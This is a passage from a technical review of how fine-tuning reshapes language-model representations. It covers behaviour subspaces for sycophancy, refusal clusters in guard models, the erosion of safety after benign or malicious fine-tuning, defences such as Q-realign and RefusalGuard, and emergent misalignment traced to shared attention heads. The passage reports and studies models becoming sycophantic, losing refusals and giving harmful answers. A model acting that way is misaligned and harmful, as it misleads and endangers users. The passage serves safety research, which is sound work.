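A reversal like this can occur when training concentrates probability on solutions that were already common. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves each of them in 1 per cent of attempts, while model B solves the first in 20 per cent and never solves the second. With 16 attempts per problem, A solves 15 per cent of the problems on average and B solves 49 per cent. With 256 attempts, A reaches 92 per cent and B reaches only 50 per cent. A falling pass@256 therefore suggests that some rare correct solutions have disappeared, though it doesn't measure how varied the remaining answers are.

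Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions, but they describe their findings as primarily correlational. RLVR could lower both effective rank and pass@256 without one affecting the other. It makes successful answers more likely and alternatives less likely, which would reduce pass@256 regardless of how the covariance of the hidden representations changed.

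### A subspace for one behaviour

Effective rank summarizes the whole cloud of representations, so it can't show whether training moved the directions involved in a particular behaviour. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked such directions for repetition, in which a model's output gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, in which a model goes along with the user's stated belief or preference. They compared 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, but their experiment on training objectives used only Llama-3.1-8B.

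They built the subspace for each behaviour in three steps:

1. Record the activations of the neurons in every feed-forward part, which are the numbers between its two weight matrices. Average them over the tokens where the behaviour appears.
2. Train a classifier to tell examples with the behaviour from examples without it, using a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. Keep the neurons with positive weights.
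3. Apply PCA to those neurons and keep enough directions to account for 90 per cent of their variance.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the second step left 26 neurons for repetition and 92 for sycophancy, and the third reduced these to 9 and 8 directions. Wang and colleagues also built a version that replaces each neuron's activation with an estimate of its contribution to the layer's output. Both versions describe activity inside the feed-forward parts, not the hidden representations passed between layers.

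Some evidence suggests that these subspaces capture more than chance patterns. Amplifying the repetition component during generation increased repetition in every model Wang and colleagues tested. For sycophancy, they found the combination of directions that matched best between each pair of models. Activations along it had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.37 for randomly chosen neurons.

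### How far SFT and DPO moved it

To compare the subspace before and after training, Wang and colleagues use projector overlap. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimension $k$, the overlap is

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_a^\top U_b\|_F^2$$

The overlap between two subspaces is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between them. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise 60 degrees apart have an overlap of (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

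Wang and colleagues trained separate models to show more (up) or less (down) of each behaviour. All their reward training used DPO, so the experiment doesn't test RLVR directly. The table gives each model's final overlap with the original model, followed by a score for the behaviour. For repetition, the score is the rate of repeated three-character sequences, and for sycophancy it is the preference for sycophantic answers.

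| Behaviour | Training | Overlap, up | Overlap, down | Score, up | Score, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | SFT | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.723 | 0.372 |
| Repetition | DPO | 0.960 | 0.920 | 0.403 | 0.434 |
| Repetition | SFT, then DPO | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.942 | 0.565 |
| Sycophancy | SFT | 0.773 | 0.804 | 0.646 | 0.330 |
| Sycophancy | DPO | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.474 | 0.436 |
| Sycophancy | SFT, then DPO | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.666 | 0.297 |

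The overlap averages 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while reward training mostly reweights it. By reweighting they mean that the subspace stays in place, but activations enter it more or less often, or its effect on the output becomes stronger or weaker.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful because DPO alone hardly changed the behaviour, and a subspace that stays in place when behaviour hardly changes is not evidence of reweighting. The model trained with DPO to be more repetitive was slightly less repetitive than the one trained to be less so. The sycophancy scores of the two DPO models differed by 0.04 in the intended direction, compared with 0.32 for the two SFT models.

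When DPO had a large effect, the subspace also moved. After SFT had raised the repetition rate to 0.723, DPO raised it to 0.942, and the subspace's overlap with the original model fell from 0.693 to 0.598.

### Unequal training

All the runs in the experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B or an SFT version of it, updated all the weights, and processed 128 examples or pairs per step. The data came from the same sources, with about 756,000 examples or pairs for repetition and 3,480 for sycophancy.

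However, the amount of training differed greatly. SFT used a peak learning rate of 0.00001 for 100 to 600 steps, and DPO used 0.0000005 for 60 steps. SFT's peak learning rate was therefore 20 times higher, and its learning rate multiplied by its number of steps was 33 to 200 times larger. AdamW's updates are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so SFT could change the weights far more, and no training setting equalized the size of the change. In the sycophancy runs, SFT also made 4.4 or 13.2 passes through its examples, compared with DPO's 2.2 passes through its pairs.

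The intermediate DPO checkpoints for sycophancy suggest that training had changed little. After six steps, at the end of learning-rate warmup, the up and down runs both had an overlap of 0.950 and a 0.355 probability of a sycophantic answer. Since training had barely begun, much of the gap between 0.950 and 1 probably comes from the estimation procedure. By step 60, the overlap had fallen by only about 0.01, and the probability was 0.370 in one run and 0.342 in the other.

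The repetition overlaps raise a different problem. The distances that Wang and colleagues report for each comparison imply that the subspaces have between 22 and 25 dimensions, not the 9 that the 90 per cent rule gives for activations. The two DPO overlaps, 0.96 and 0.92, equal 24/25 and 23/25. Those are the values one would get if each subspace contained every selected neuron and training had led the classifier to replace one or two neurons out of 25. Sparse classifiers can easily switch between neurons with similar activity, so these overlaps may partly reflect which neurons the classifier selected. The reported total of 26 distinct neurons is also inconsistent with the SFT overlap of 0.693, because two 24-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space must overlap by at least 0.917.

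"Rewriting" may also overstate what SFT does. Wang and colleagues used a measure related to the Fisher score to test how well the original subspace separated examples with and without the behaviour in the fine-tuned models. After SFT, the original subspace separated them 81 to 97 per cent as well as the new one did. Wang and colleagues interpret values near 100 per cent as a sign that the original subspace still explains the behaviour.

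The researchers also acknowledge that overlap alone can't show how DPO changes behaviour. Their measures of how often the model uses the subspace and how strongly the subspace affects the output varied with the behaviour and the estimation method. The results are good evidence that these SFT runs moved the subspaces further than these DPO runs did, but not that the objective caused the difference.

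Wang and colleagues group DPO with reward training, whereas in Tülu 3.1 DPO changed the effective rank in the same direction as SFT. These findings are compatible because representations can spread more evenly over many directions while the few directions associated with sycophancy stay the same.

### When the shape changes

Comparisons of final checkpoints don't show when the changes occurred. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) tracked the timing in TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. Persistent homology joins all points closer than a chosen distance and records which separate groups and loops appear and disappear as that distance grows. Those that last over a wide range of distances describe the overall shape of the point cloud, while brief ones are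 often noise.

Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA in three separate runs, using the preferred answers from helpful, harmless and mixed conversations. All three runs used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the study compares training data rather than training methods, although they call the three conditions alignment objectives. At each checkpoint, they took the last token's vector for each of 250 prompts and measured how much the pattern of loops formed by these vectors had changed since the previous checkpoint.

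The change peaked within the first 20 steps in the nine runs on Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral, although training lasted 300 or 400 steps. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data, the first third of training accounted for a significantly larger share of the change than it did when the order of the checkpoints was shuffled. During this early burst, the three kinds of data produced statistically indistinguishable changes in the three models that were trained repeatedly with different random seeds.

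Like the loops, the centroid, the total variance and the average distance between points changed rapidly at first. They settled sooner, by about step 35 in Gemma, while the pattern of loops kept changing. Malhotra and colleagues interpret this continued change as reorganization that simpler measures don't detect. Part of it may be minor reshuffling, because even a random cloud of points of the same size and dimension contains about 238 loops.

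The model's output probabilities also changed fastest near the beginning. The peak in the loops came five steps before this fastest change in five of the nine runs and at the same checkpoint in the other four. This is weak evidence that the representations changed before the outputs, because the checkpoints were five steps apart.

The starting model affected the direction of change. Persistent homology also records the distances at which separate groups merge, and an entropy measures how evenly these distances are distributed. During fine-tuning, this entropy fell in the three models that had only been pretrained but rose in Phi-3, which had already been instruction-tuned. One instruction-tuned model isn't enough to establish a rule, and this entropy isn't the same as effective rank. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about comparing objectives in Tülu 3.1, where each objective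 started from a different model.

### Weights that keep their singular values

All these changes in representations come from changes in the weights, yet one property of the weight matrices stays almost constant. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared models before and after SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. They studied 12 training chains with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

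$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the input space, the columns of $U$ are directions in the output space, and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values. The matrix scales the input's component along each direction in $V$ by the matching singular value and maps it to the matching direction in $U$.

The cosine between the lists of singular values before and after training exceeded 0.9999 in every case. Uniform scaling does not affect the cosine, so the singular values could all have grown or shrunk by the same factor. Apart from such scaling, the list as a whole changed by at most about 1.4 per cent.

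A matrix can keep its singular values and still send particular inputs somewhere else. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices $W$ and $W'$ both have singular values of 2 and 1, but $W$ sends the input (1, 0) to (2, 0), while $W'$ sends it to (0, 1). The effective rank of the outputs can also differ, because it depends on the inputs. If the inputs have covariance $C$, the outputs of $W$ have covariance $WCW^\top$. Suppose the inputs vary independently along the two axes, with variances of 4 and 1. The outputs of $W$ then have variances of 16 and 1 and a RankMe of 1.25, while the outputs of $W'$ have variances of 4 and 4 and a RankMe of 2.

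This difference between weights and outputs can reconcile the results from Tülu 3.1 with those of Qi and colleagues. RankMe depends on the eigenvalues of the representations' covariance, and training can change these by altering which input directions the weight matrices amplify. Real updates are much smaller than the one in the example, but their effects accumulate over many layers. This explanation is an inference from how the networks work, since Qi and colleagues studied only weights and task scores.

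They also tested whether the small changes in singular values mattered. They split each weight change into three parts. The first alters the singular values, the second mixes the existing input and output directions, and the third adds directions that the original matrix did not use. They then removed the first part and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had improved the average score by at least a point, the models stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained version.

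The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points. Without the changes to its singular values, it often kept reconsidering its answer and never finished. The word "Wait" appeared an average of 172 times per response, up from 46.

The 24 successes are less surprising than they seem, because the part of a change that alters the singular values is usually tiny. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 4,096 singular values but millions of entries, so nearly any change falls mostly outside that part. Qi and colleagues therefore also removed random changes of the same size. Only two chains had large enough changes in their singular values for a useful comparison. In one, removing those changes lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing random ones lowered it by 15.2. In the other, which contained the exception, the changes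 to the singular values mattered more than the random ones.

Qi and colleagues compared the weight changes from SFT and reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, its weight change was 0.4 to 17 per cent as large as the total, so SFT produced most of the weight change in these pipelines. But in the one chain with controlled SFT and reinforcement learning runs, the two weight changes were nearly identical in size and direction. They conclude that the algorithm's name isn't enough to predict how the weights change, and that data and computation matter more. If this also holds for activations, the unequal amounts of training could account for much of the contrast between SFT and DPO in Llama-3.1-8B.

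## How safety-related clusters form and how further training alters them

Safety training teaches a chat model to answer some requests and refuse others, which in effect gives every prompt a label. Refusals are worded similarly ("I can't help with that"), while helpful answers vary as much as the requests do. If prompts with similar outputs have similar representations in later layers, as they did in the models that answered with a letter, harmful prompts should cluster together in those layers.

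### Requests in an artificial language

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, first looked for such groups in small transformers that they trained on an artificial language. Each input has task symbols, which stand for an operation such as "design", and a string of text symbols, which stands for the operation's object, such as "bicycle" or "bomb". A grammar generates the strings, and each task replaces their symbols by a fixed one-to-one rule. Whether an input is harmful depends on the combination of task and text. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are both safe, so the network can't separate safe from unsafe inputs using a single symbol.

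The networks first learned the language and then to follow every instruction. In the safety stage, they learned to follow the safe instructions and output a single "null" symbol for the unsafe ones. Jain and colleagues compared three methods for this stage: supervised examples, DPO, and unlearning, which directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answer. They also compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions of similar structure.

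The Llama chat models differ from the originals in instruction training as well as safety training, so differences in their representations are harder to attribute to safety training alone. The artificial networks therefore provide better evidence that safety training itself creates the groups.

### Two groups in the deeper layers

For each input $x$, Jain and colleagues averaged the activations of a layer's feed-forward part over several tokens. Call this average $a(x)$, and let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$ be the centroids of the safe and unsafe inputs. They then computed

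$$\tau(x) = \|a(x)-\mu_U\| - \|a(x)-\mu_S\|$$

$\tau$ is positive if an input lies closer to the safe centroid and negative if it lies closer to the unsafe one. The separation between the two groups is the average $\tau$ of the safe inputs minus the average $\tau$ of the unsafe ones. If the centroids are 10 units apart and every point lies exactly on its own centroid, $\tau$ is 10 for safe inputs and −10 for unsafe ones, so the separation is 20. If the two groups scatter over the same region, the separation is close to 0.

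In both the artificial networks and the Llama chat models, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate groups, most clearly in the deeper layers. In the artificial networks, DPO and unlearning separated the groups more than supervised examples did, and DPO separated them more at a higher learning rate. However, $\tau$ does not adjust for within-class spread, so, like the centroid distance, it also rises when activations simply get larger, whether from depth or from stronger training.

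Safety training also changed the shape of the unsafe group but left the safe group much the same. By the end, a single direction accounted for nearly 62 per cent of the unsafe group's variance, compared with 12 per cent for the safe group. The unsafe inputs were therefore stretched along a line rather than shrunk to a point, as they would be in neural collapse. One possible reason is that the new weights respond more strongly to some unsafe inputs than to others.

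### Where the weight change writes

To find out what drives the groups apart, Jain and colleagues examined the first feed-forward matrix in each of the last two layers. Write $W$ for this matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ for the change. The matrix has more outputs than inputs, so there are output directions that it can't reach. For example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

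$W$ sets the third output to zero for every input. Suppose a safe input is (1, 0) and an unsafe one is (0, 1). Before safety training, their outputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are 1.41 units apart. Adding $\Delta W$ doesn't change the safe output but moves the unsafe one to (0, 1, 2), which increases the distance to 2.45.

Jain and colleagues found this pattern in the trained networks. They took the main output directions of $\Delta W$ and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of each lay outside the directions that $W$ reaches. The values were high, and much higher than in a control network given more ordinary instruction training instead.

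The comparison with the control matters more than the high values. In a standard transformer, the first feed-forward matrix has four times as many outputs as inputs, so it can span at most a quarter of the output dimensions. A random change would therefore score about $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87. The control's low values show that ordinary training, unlike safety training, mostly reuses directions the weights already span.

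The learned weight change, $\Delta W$, had a clear effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. It thus adds a component to unsafe inputs that the earlier weights could hardly produce, which is enough to make them form a separate group.

Jain and colleagues also varied the strength of the weight change by using $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. The groups moved further apart as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 and beyond. With $\alpha$ above 1, the network trained on supervised examples resisted misuse better and still performed well on safe inputs. The weight change therefore causes both the separation and the refusals. This experiment cannot establish whether the separation causes the refusals, because changing $\alpha$ alters both at once.

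### Guard models after harmless training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after safety training to adapt it to a particular job. Hossain and colleagues studied how this affects guard models such as WildGuard, which screen requests sent to another model. They used LoRA to train three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, making three passes through the data in fewer than 200 updates. The table shows the share of 20 harmful prompts that each model refused and how the representations of harmful and harmless prompts were arranged in the last layer measured, including the Fisher score (the distance between the two groups' centers relative to the spread within each group).

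| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Fisher score before | Fisher score after | Centroid distance before | Centroid distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 12.19 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 12.34 | 9.97 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 | 11.03 | 7.94 |

The two classes partially merged in LlamaGuard-3. Their centroids moved closer together, and their combined spread grew slightly, from about 19.9 to 21.2. BERT's preposition meanings similarly moved closer together when training no longer required the model to distinguish them. However, LlamaGuard-3 refused three of the 20 harmful prompts after training, up from one before, so the merger did not reduce refusals in this test.

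Hossain and colleagues propose that guard models store safety information in a few directions, which makes it efficient to use and easy to overwrite. As evidence, they report that 32 "safety directions" captured 77 per cent of the movement in Granite Guardian, 65 per cent in WildGuard and 51 per cent in LlamaGuard-3. But the method that selects these directions also picks directions in which prompts of the same class vary most. With only 58 different prompts, 32 directions can cover most of that variation, so they might capture much of the movement whether or not it concerned safety.

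### Separate groups and failed refusals

WildGuard's groups stayed as far apart as before relative to their spread, but its refusals fell from seven of the 20 prompts to one. This can happen when fine-tuning shifts both groups in the same direction. Suppose a model's output step produces a refusal when a prompt's representation lies above 0 on some axis. Harmful prompts lie around 1 and harmless ones around −1, each with a spread of 0.5, which gives a Fisher score of 2. If fine-tuning moves every representation down by 2 units, the harmful prompts lie around −1 and the harmless ones around −3. The Fisher score is still 2, but both groups are now below 0, so the model no longer refuses anything.

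The Fisher score measures how separate the classes are from each other, not where they lie relative to the boundary that the model uses. The classes could also stay apart along a direction that doesn't affect the next token. In either case, a researcher could still train a classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts, even though the model failed to act on the difference.

Hossain and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for WildGuard's failure. In one passage, they attribute it to disruption of the decision step that follows the representations and say that the representations themselves did not collapse. In another, they say that the geometry separating the classes had eroded, citing the fall in centroid distance. The first explanation needs correcting because LoRA changed only the attention and feed-forward matrices, leaving the unembedding vectors fixed. If the measurements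 come from the last layer, the representations must therefore have moved relative to an unchanged output step.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the Fisher score and CKA predict safety behaviour better than how far representations move. But after harmless training, the Fisher score and the refusal rate moved in opposite directions in two of the three models. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty on movement along the safety directions, both measures were higher in all three models than without the penalty.

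### Twenty prompts and a keyword search

The evidence for WildGuard's failure is limited. If fine-tuning had no effect, a difference as large as seven refusals against one would still arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. A program counted refusals by searching the replies for keywords. Before any fine-tuning, it classed 90 per cent of LlamaGuard-3's replies and 65 per cent of WildGuard's as neither refusal nor compliance. Guard models normally give a verdict such as "unsafe", so a search for refusals can easily miss correct detections.

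A separate test is further evidence of the decline in WildGuard. Hossain and colleagues ran the model on four public sets of harmful requests and used LlamaGuard-3 to judge the replies. The rate of harmful replies rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent after the Alpaca training, a much smaller change than the fall in refusals.

The prompts used to measure the geometry are another weakness. The researchers had only 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, so they repeated prompts to reach 40 in each class, which added no information. The harmless prompts were all factual questions, while the harmful ones concerned subjects such as weapons, fraud and drug synthesis. The two groups therefore differed in topic as well as in harm, a problem that Jain and colleagues avoided by using the same tasks in safe and unsafe inputs. The paper also reports a second set of values for WildGuard, with Fisher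 scores of 0.118 and 0.153 and centroid distances of 37.1 and 62.7. These values can't come from the same layer and prompts as the scores near 1.

### What Granite Guardian's zeros may mean

Granite Guardian's results after the Alpaca training are suspicious, although they look like the clearest case of two groups merging. Its Fisher score, centroid distance, CKA with the original model and cosine between old and new representations were all 0.00. Losing the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts wouldn't by itself produce these values. With so few prompts, chance differences between the two groups would still give a Fisher score of about 0.14 or higher.

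A centroid distance of 0.00 suggests that the model gave almost the same vector for every prompt. All the values would fit if those vectors contained only zeros, or if the model produced invalid numbers that the analysis recorded as zeros. The measured movement along the safety directions would then be the length of the original vectors in those directions.

The model's replies are also consistent with a general breakdown. None counted as a refusal or as compliance, and Hossain and colleagues describe such output as off-topic and incoherent. A model that can no longer write a sensible reply will also stop refusing, so the lack of refusals is weak evidence of how harmless training affects safety in particular. Testing the same model on harmless requests would help to distinguish a general breakdown from a specific loss of safety. With the penalty on movement, Granite Guardian refused 75 per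 cent of the harmful prompts and had a Fisher score of 0.55, so the failure in the ordinary run did not occur in that one.

### Harmless and malicious data in Llama 2

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, compared harmless training data with data that included some malicious examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and measured its harmful score, a percentage for which lower values are safer, on a set of dangerous requests:

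| Malicious share of the training data | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.07 |
| 5% | 40.38 |
| 10% | 44.23 |
| 15% | 48.08 |
| 20% | 50.96 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone left this model mostly safe, unlike Granite Guardian. Nearly all the damage came when malicious examples were added, and the first 5 per cent did far more harm than the next 15.

Tan and colleagues measured separability by dividing the distance between the harmless and malicious centroids by the average distance of a point from its own centroid. For classes of equal size, this ratio is twice the Fisher score that Hossain and colleagues would report for the same points. The original chat model separated the two kinds of prompt best in its middle and deeper layers. Fine-tuning reduced the separation in most layers, more so with malicious data. The harmful score was still only 3.07 after harmless training, so this model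 apparently lost some separation without losing much safety, the reverse of what happened in WildGuard.

They also generated replies directly from the representations of intermediate layers. The original model refused nearly every malicious prompt when replies were generated from about layer 20 of 32 onwards. The model whose data included 5 per cent malicious examples refused fewer than 20 per cent, even at layer 30. Replies from intermediate layers are less fluent, and as with the intermediate predictions in OLMo2, a low refusal rate at layer 20 doesn't prove that the information about harm is missing there.

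Tan and colleagues then tried to restore the separation. Their method, Q-realign, works during quantization, a common step that stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Normally the aim is to keep every activation close to its original value. Q-realign does this only for harmless prompts. For a malicious prompt with representation $h$, it lowers

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}\big)$$

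where $w$ and $b$ define the flat boundary that a linear classifier learned between malicious and harmless prompts in the original chat model. The loss shrinks as $h$ moves further onto the malicious side.

In the model trained with 5 per cent malicious data, the harmful score fell from 40.38 to 7.88. Separability and refusals from intermediate layers also rose across most of the network, while MMLU accuracy dropped from 47.97 to 47.23 per cent.

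This comes closer to testing cause and effect than a comparison of finished models does, because the method changes the representations of malicious prompts and the model's behaviour then changes. However, it separates the two groups by pushing malicious prompts back towards the side they occupied in the original model, where the later layers and the output step presumably turned them into refusals. The result is therefore consistent with WildGuard's failure if the position of malicious prompts matters more than their distance from the other group. Researchers could test this by pushing malicious prompts equally far in another direction and checking whether the model still refuses them.

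### Position relative to the old refusal directions

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured position instead of separation. They identified a small set of directions associated with refusal in a safety-trained model and followed the representations of harmful prompts while the model trained on a handful of harmful examples. Let $P$ project a vector $h$ onto the space spanned by the original refusal directions. Their measures of alignment and strength then simplify to

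$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\|Ph\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad \text{magnitude} = \|Ph\|$$

They also estimated the refusal directions afresh at later checkpoints. Their measure of drift is 1 minus the average cosine of the $k$ principal angles $\theta_i$ between the old and new spaces:

$$\text{drift} = 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\theta_i$$

Drift is 0 if the spaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. A fourth measure, interference, is the share of a training update's length that lies along the old refusal directions.

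In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alignment and magnitude fell during the harmful training, while drift, interference and the rate of successful attacks rose. All five changed steadily within a single kind of training, so they would correlate whether or not one caused another.

The measures also can't distinguish a representation that points toward refusal from one that points away from it. Suppose there is a single refusal direction, (1, 0), and a harmful prompt has the representation (3, 4). Its alignment is 0.6 and its magnitude is 3. If training moves the prompt to (−3, 4), it points away from refusal, but both values stay the same. The measures also exclude harmless prompts, so they can't show whether harmful and harmless prompts have merged. A model could score well on separability and badly on alignment, or the reverse.

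The RefusalGuard paper tests a training method that leaves the model's weights fixed and learns small edits to its hidden representations, with a penalty on any part of an edit that lies along the original refusal directions. After harmful training with LoRA, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time on one benchmark, compared with 0.85 per cent after RefusalGuard. Editing the representations without the penalty also weakened refusal, so fixed weights alone don't explain the protection.

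Preventing the representations of harmful prompts from shifting along these directions seems to help the model keep refusing. However, accuracy on school mathematics problems was lower with RefusalGuard (67 per cent) than with LoRA (76 per cent). The experiment's training data directly taught the model to comply with harmful requests, so the drift curves can't explain why a guard model might fail after training on harmless instructions.

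### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, a model that has learned to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to medicine.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and found that it gave harmful answers to harmless questions but showed no strong sign of misalignment on a benchmark of harmful requests. A model might therefore become misaligned in this sense while still keeping harmful and harmless requests well apart. To study the change, researchers compare the representations of good and bad answers instead of those of safe and unsafe prompts.

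*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) is the main evidence for a common geometric change. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that the earlier study found similar directions for misalignment in separately fine-tuned models, and that interventions based on one model's direction could suppress misaligned behaviour in another. If this holds generally, fine-tuning on different kinds of harmful advice leads to much the same internal change.

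### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share the parts that produce the change. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For 50 prompts, they took an aligned and a misaligned answer and averaged each answer's hidden representations at a given layer. The misalignment direction is the mean difference between the two averages.

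Most of the analysis used layer 23 of 36. At the end of a prompt, before the model began its answer, the cosine between its representation and this direction was 0.07 to 0.09 higher than in the original model. By this measure the shift was small, although the three models gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of a wider set of prompts.

Attention in each layer is split into several heads, each of which gathers its own mix of information from the text. Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the representation along the misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads this way, and three heads ranked in the top five in all three models.

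They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model while it generated answers. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
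| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The selected heads contribute more to the misaligned answers than other heads in the same layers. Replacing them greatly reduced the rate of misaligned answers in the finance and sports models. The reduction was much smaller in the medical model, where replacing random heads also lowered the rate by about five points. The answers did not become less coherent.

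The evidence that the models share a mechanism is weaker. The generation test replaced all five heads, including the two that were not common to all three models. Haseeb and Tahir separately transplanted only the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, the transplanted heads reproduced between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect of the model's own heads, but this test measured the model's preference between two fixed answers, not what it would write.

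Some overlap is also expected because all three models started from the same weights and the medical model wrote all the answers used to find the directions. Differences in the content or style of those answers could have made the three directions more similar. The generation and transplant tests used only nine prompts, and each kind of advice had only one training run. The results can't show whether the same heads would matter in another run or in another family of models.

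### Drift that did not follow behaviour

Rao and colleagues looked for an internal signal that would show when misalignment begins. They trained their 14-billion-parameter model in alternating phases of risky and safe financial advice, using LoRA additions of rank 1 or rank 32. At every fifth step, they compared the direction in which the LoRA weights had been moving with the direction in which they moved next. If $v_t$ contains the weights at step $t$, the measure is

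$$\cos(v_{t+5}-v_t,\ v_{t-5}-v_t)$$

The measure is −1 if the weights continue in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. Earlier work reported a sharp turn in the weights at the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw one spike in the measure, near step 200, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

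Rao and colleagues call this representational drift, but they measured weights, not hidden representations. Their result doesn't contradict the finding that misaligned models share a direction, because two training runs can follow irregular paths through weight space and still move the representations towards the same place. They also measured the two LoRA matrices separately, although the model uses only their product. At rank 32, both matrices can rotate in ways that cancel out. This would register as drift even though the model's output is unchanged. The result does challenge the use of turning points in the weights as a warning sign of misalignment.

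Rao and colleagues' other main finding is that much of the models' apparent recovery from misalignment came from differences in answer length in the training data. At first, misaligned models seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then resisted further misalignment, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers rewrote the data so that the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again after recovering.

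The same problem could affect the search for misalignment directions. If good and bad answers differ in length or style, the mean difference between their representations will reflect those differences as well as any difference in values. A stronger test would match the answers in length, then track the hidden representations along the resulting direction throughout training to see whether they move before the model's answers change.

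## Whether wider separation brings better generalisation

Generalisation means doing well on inputs that were not in the training data. Researchers test it in three ways, and a model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The first test uses new film reviews from the same source. The second tests the model under a distribution shift, keeping the two labels but changing the inputs, perhaps to reviews of kitchen appliances. The third tests transfer to a new task, such as recognising the film's genre, by training a new classifier on the frozen representations.

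Wider separation could plausibly help on the first test and hurt on the third. Training that draws all positive reviews together may also shrink the differences between reviews of comedies and reviews of thrillers.

### The margin argument

The margin of a flat boundary is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. If every new example is closer than the margin to a training example with the same label, the boundary classifies all the new examples correctly, because each is on the same side as that training example.

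A classical theorem about the perceptron, an early learning rule for linear classifiers, is more general. Suppose all points lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, and some boundary through the origin separates the classes with margin $\gamma$. The perceptron then makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ mistakes, regardless of the number of examples or dimensions. With $R = 10$, the bound is 400 mistakes for a margin of 0.5 and 25 for a margin of 2. Doubling every vector doubles both $R$ and $\gamma$, so the bound stays the same.

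The theorem assumes that the points are fixed before learning starts. In fine-tuning, the examples that define the margin also shape the representation, so a network can push its training examples far from the boundary and leave new ones close to it. Zhou and Srikumar saw signs of this in BERT, where the distances between labels in the training data became less similar to those in the test data. The boundary also has to be the one the model uses to make its decisions. WildGuard's two classes stayed about as separate as before, relative to their spread, while its refusals fell.

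### Within-class variance and late generalisation

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, avoid the first problem by describing new examples directly. They divide all last-layer representations by the length of the longest possible one. Let $v_c$ be the mean squared distance of new examples of class $c$ from their centroid, and let $m_{ck}$ be the distance from that centroid to the model's boundary with class $k$, or 0 if the centroid is on the wrong side. If $p_c$ is the share of examples in class $c$, then

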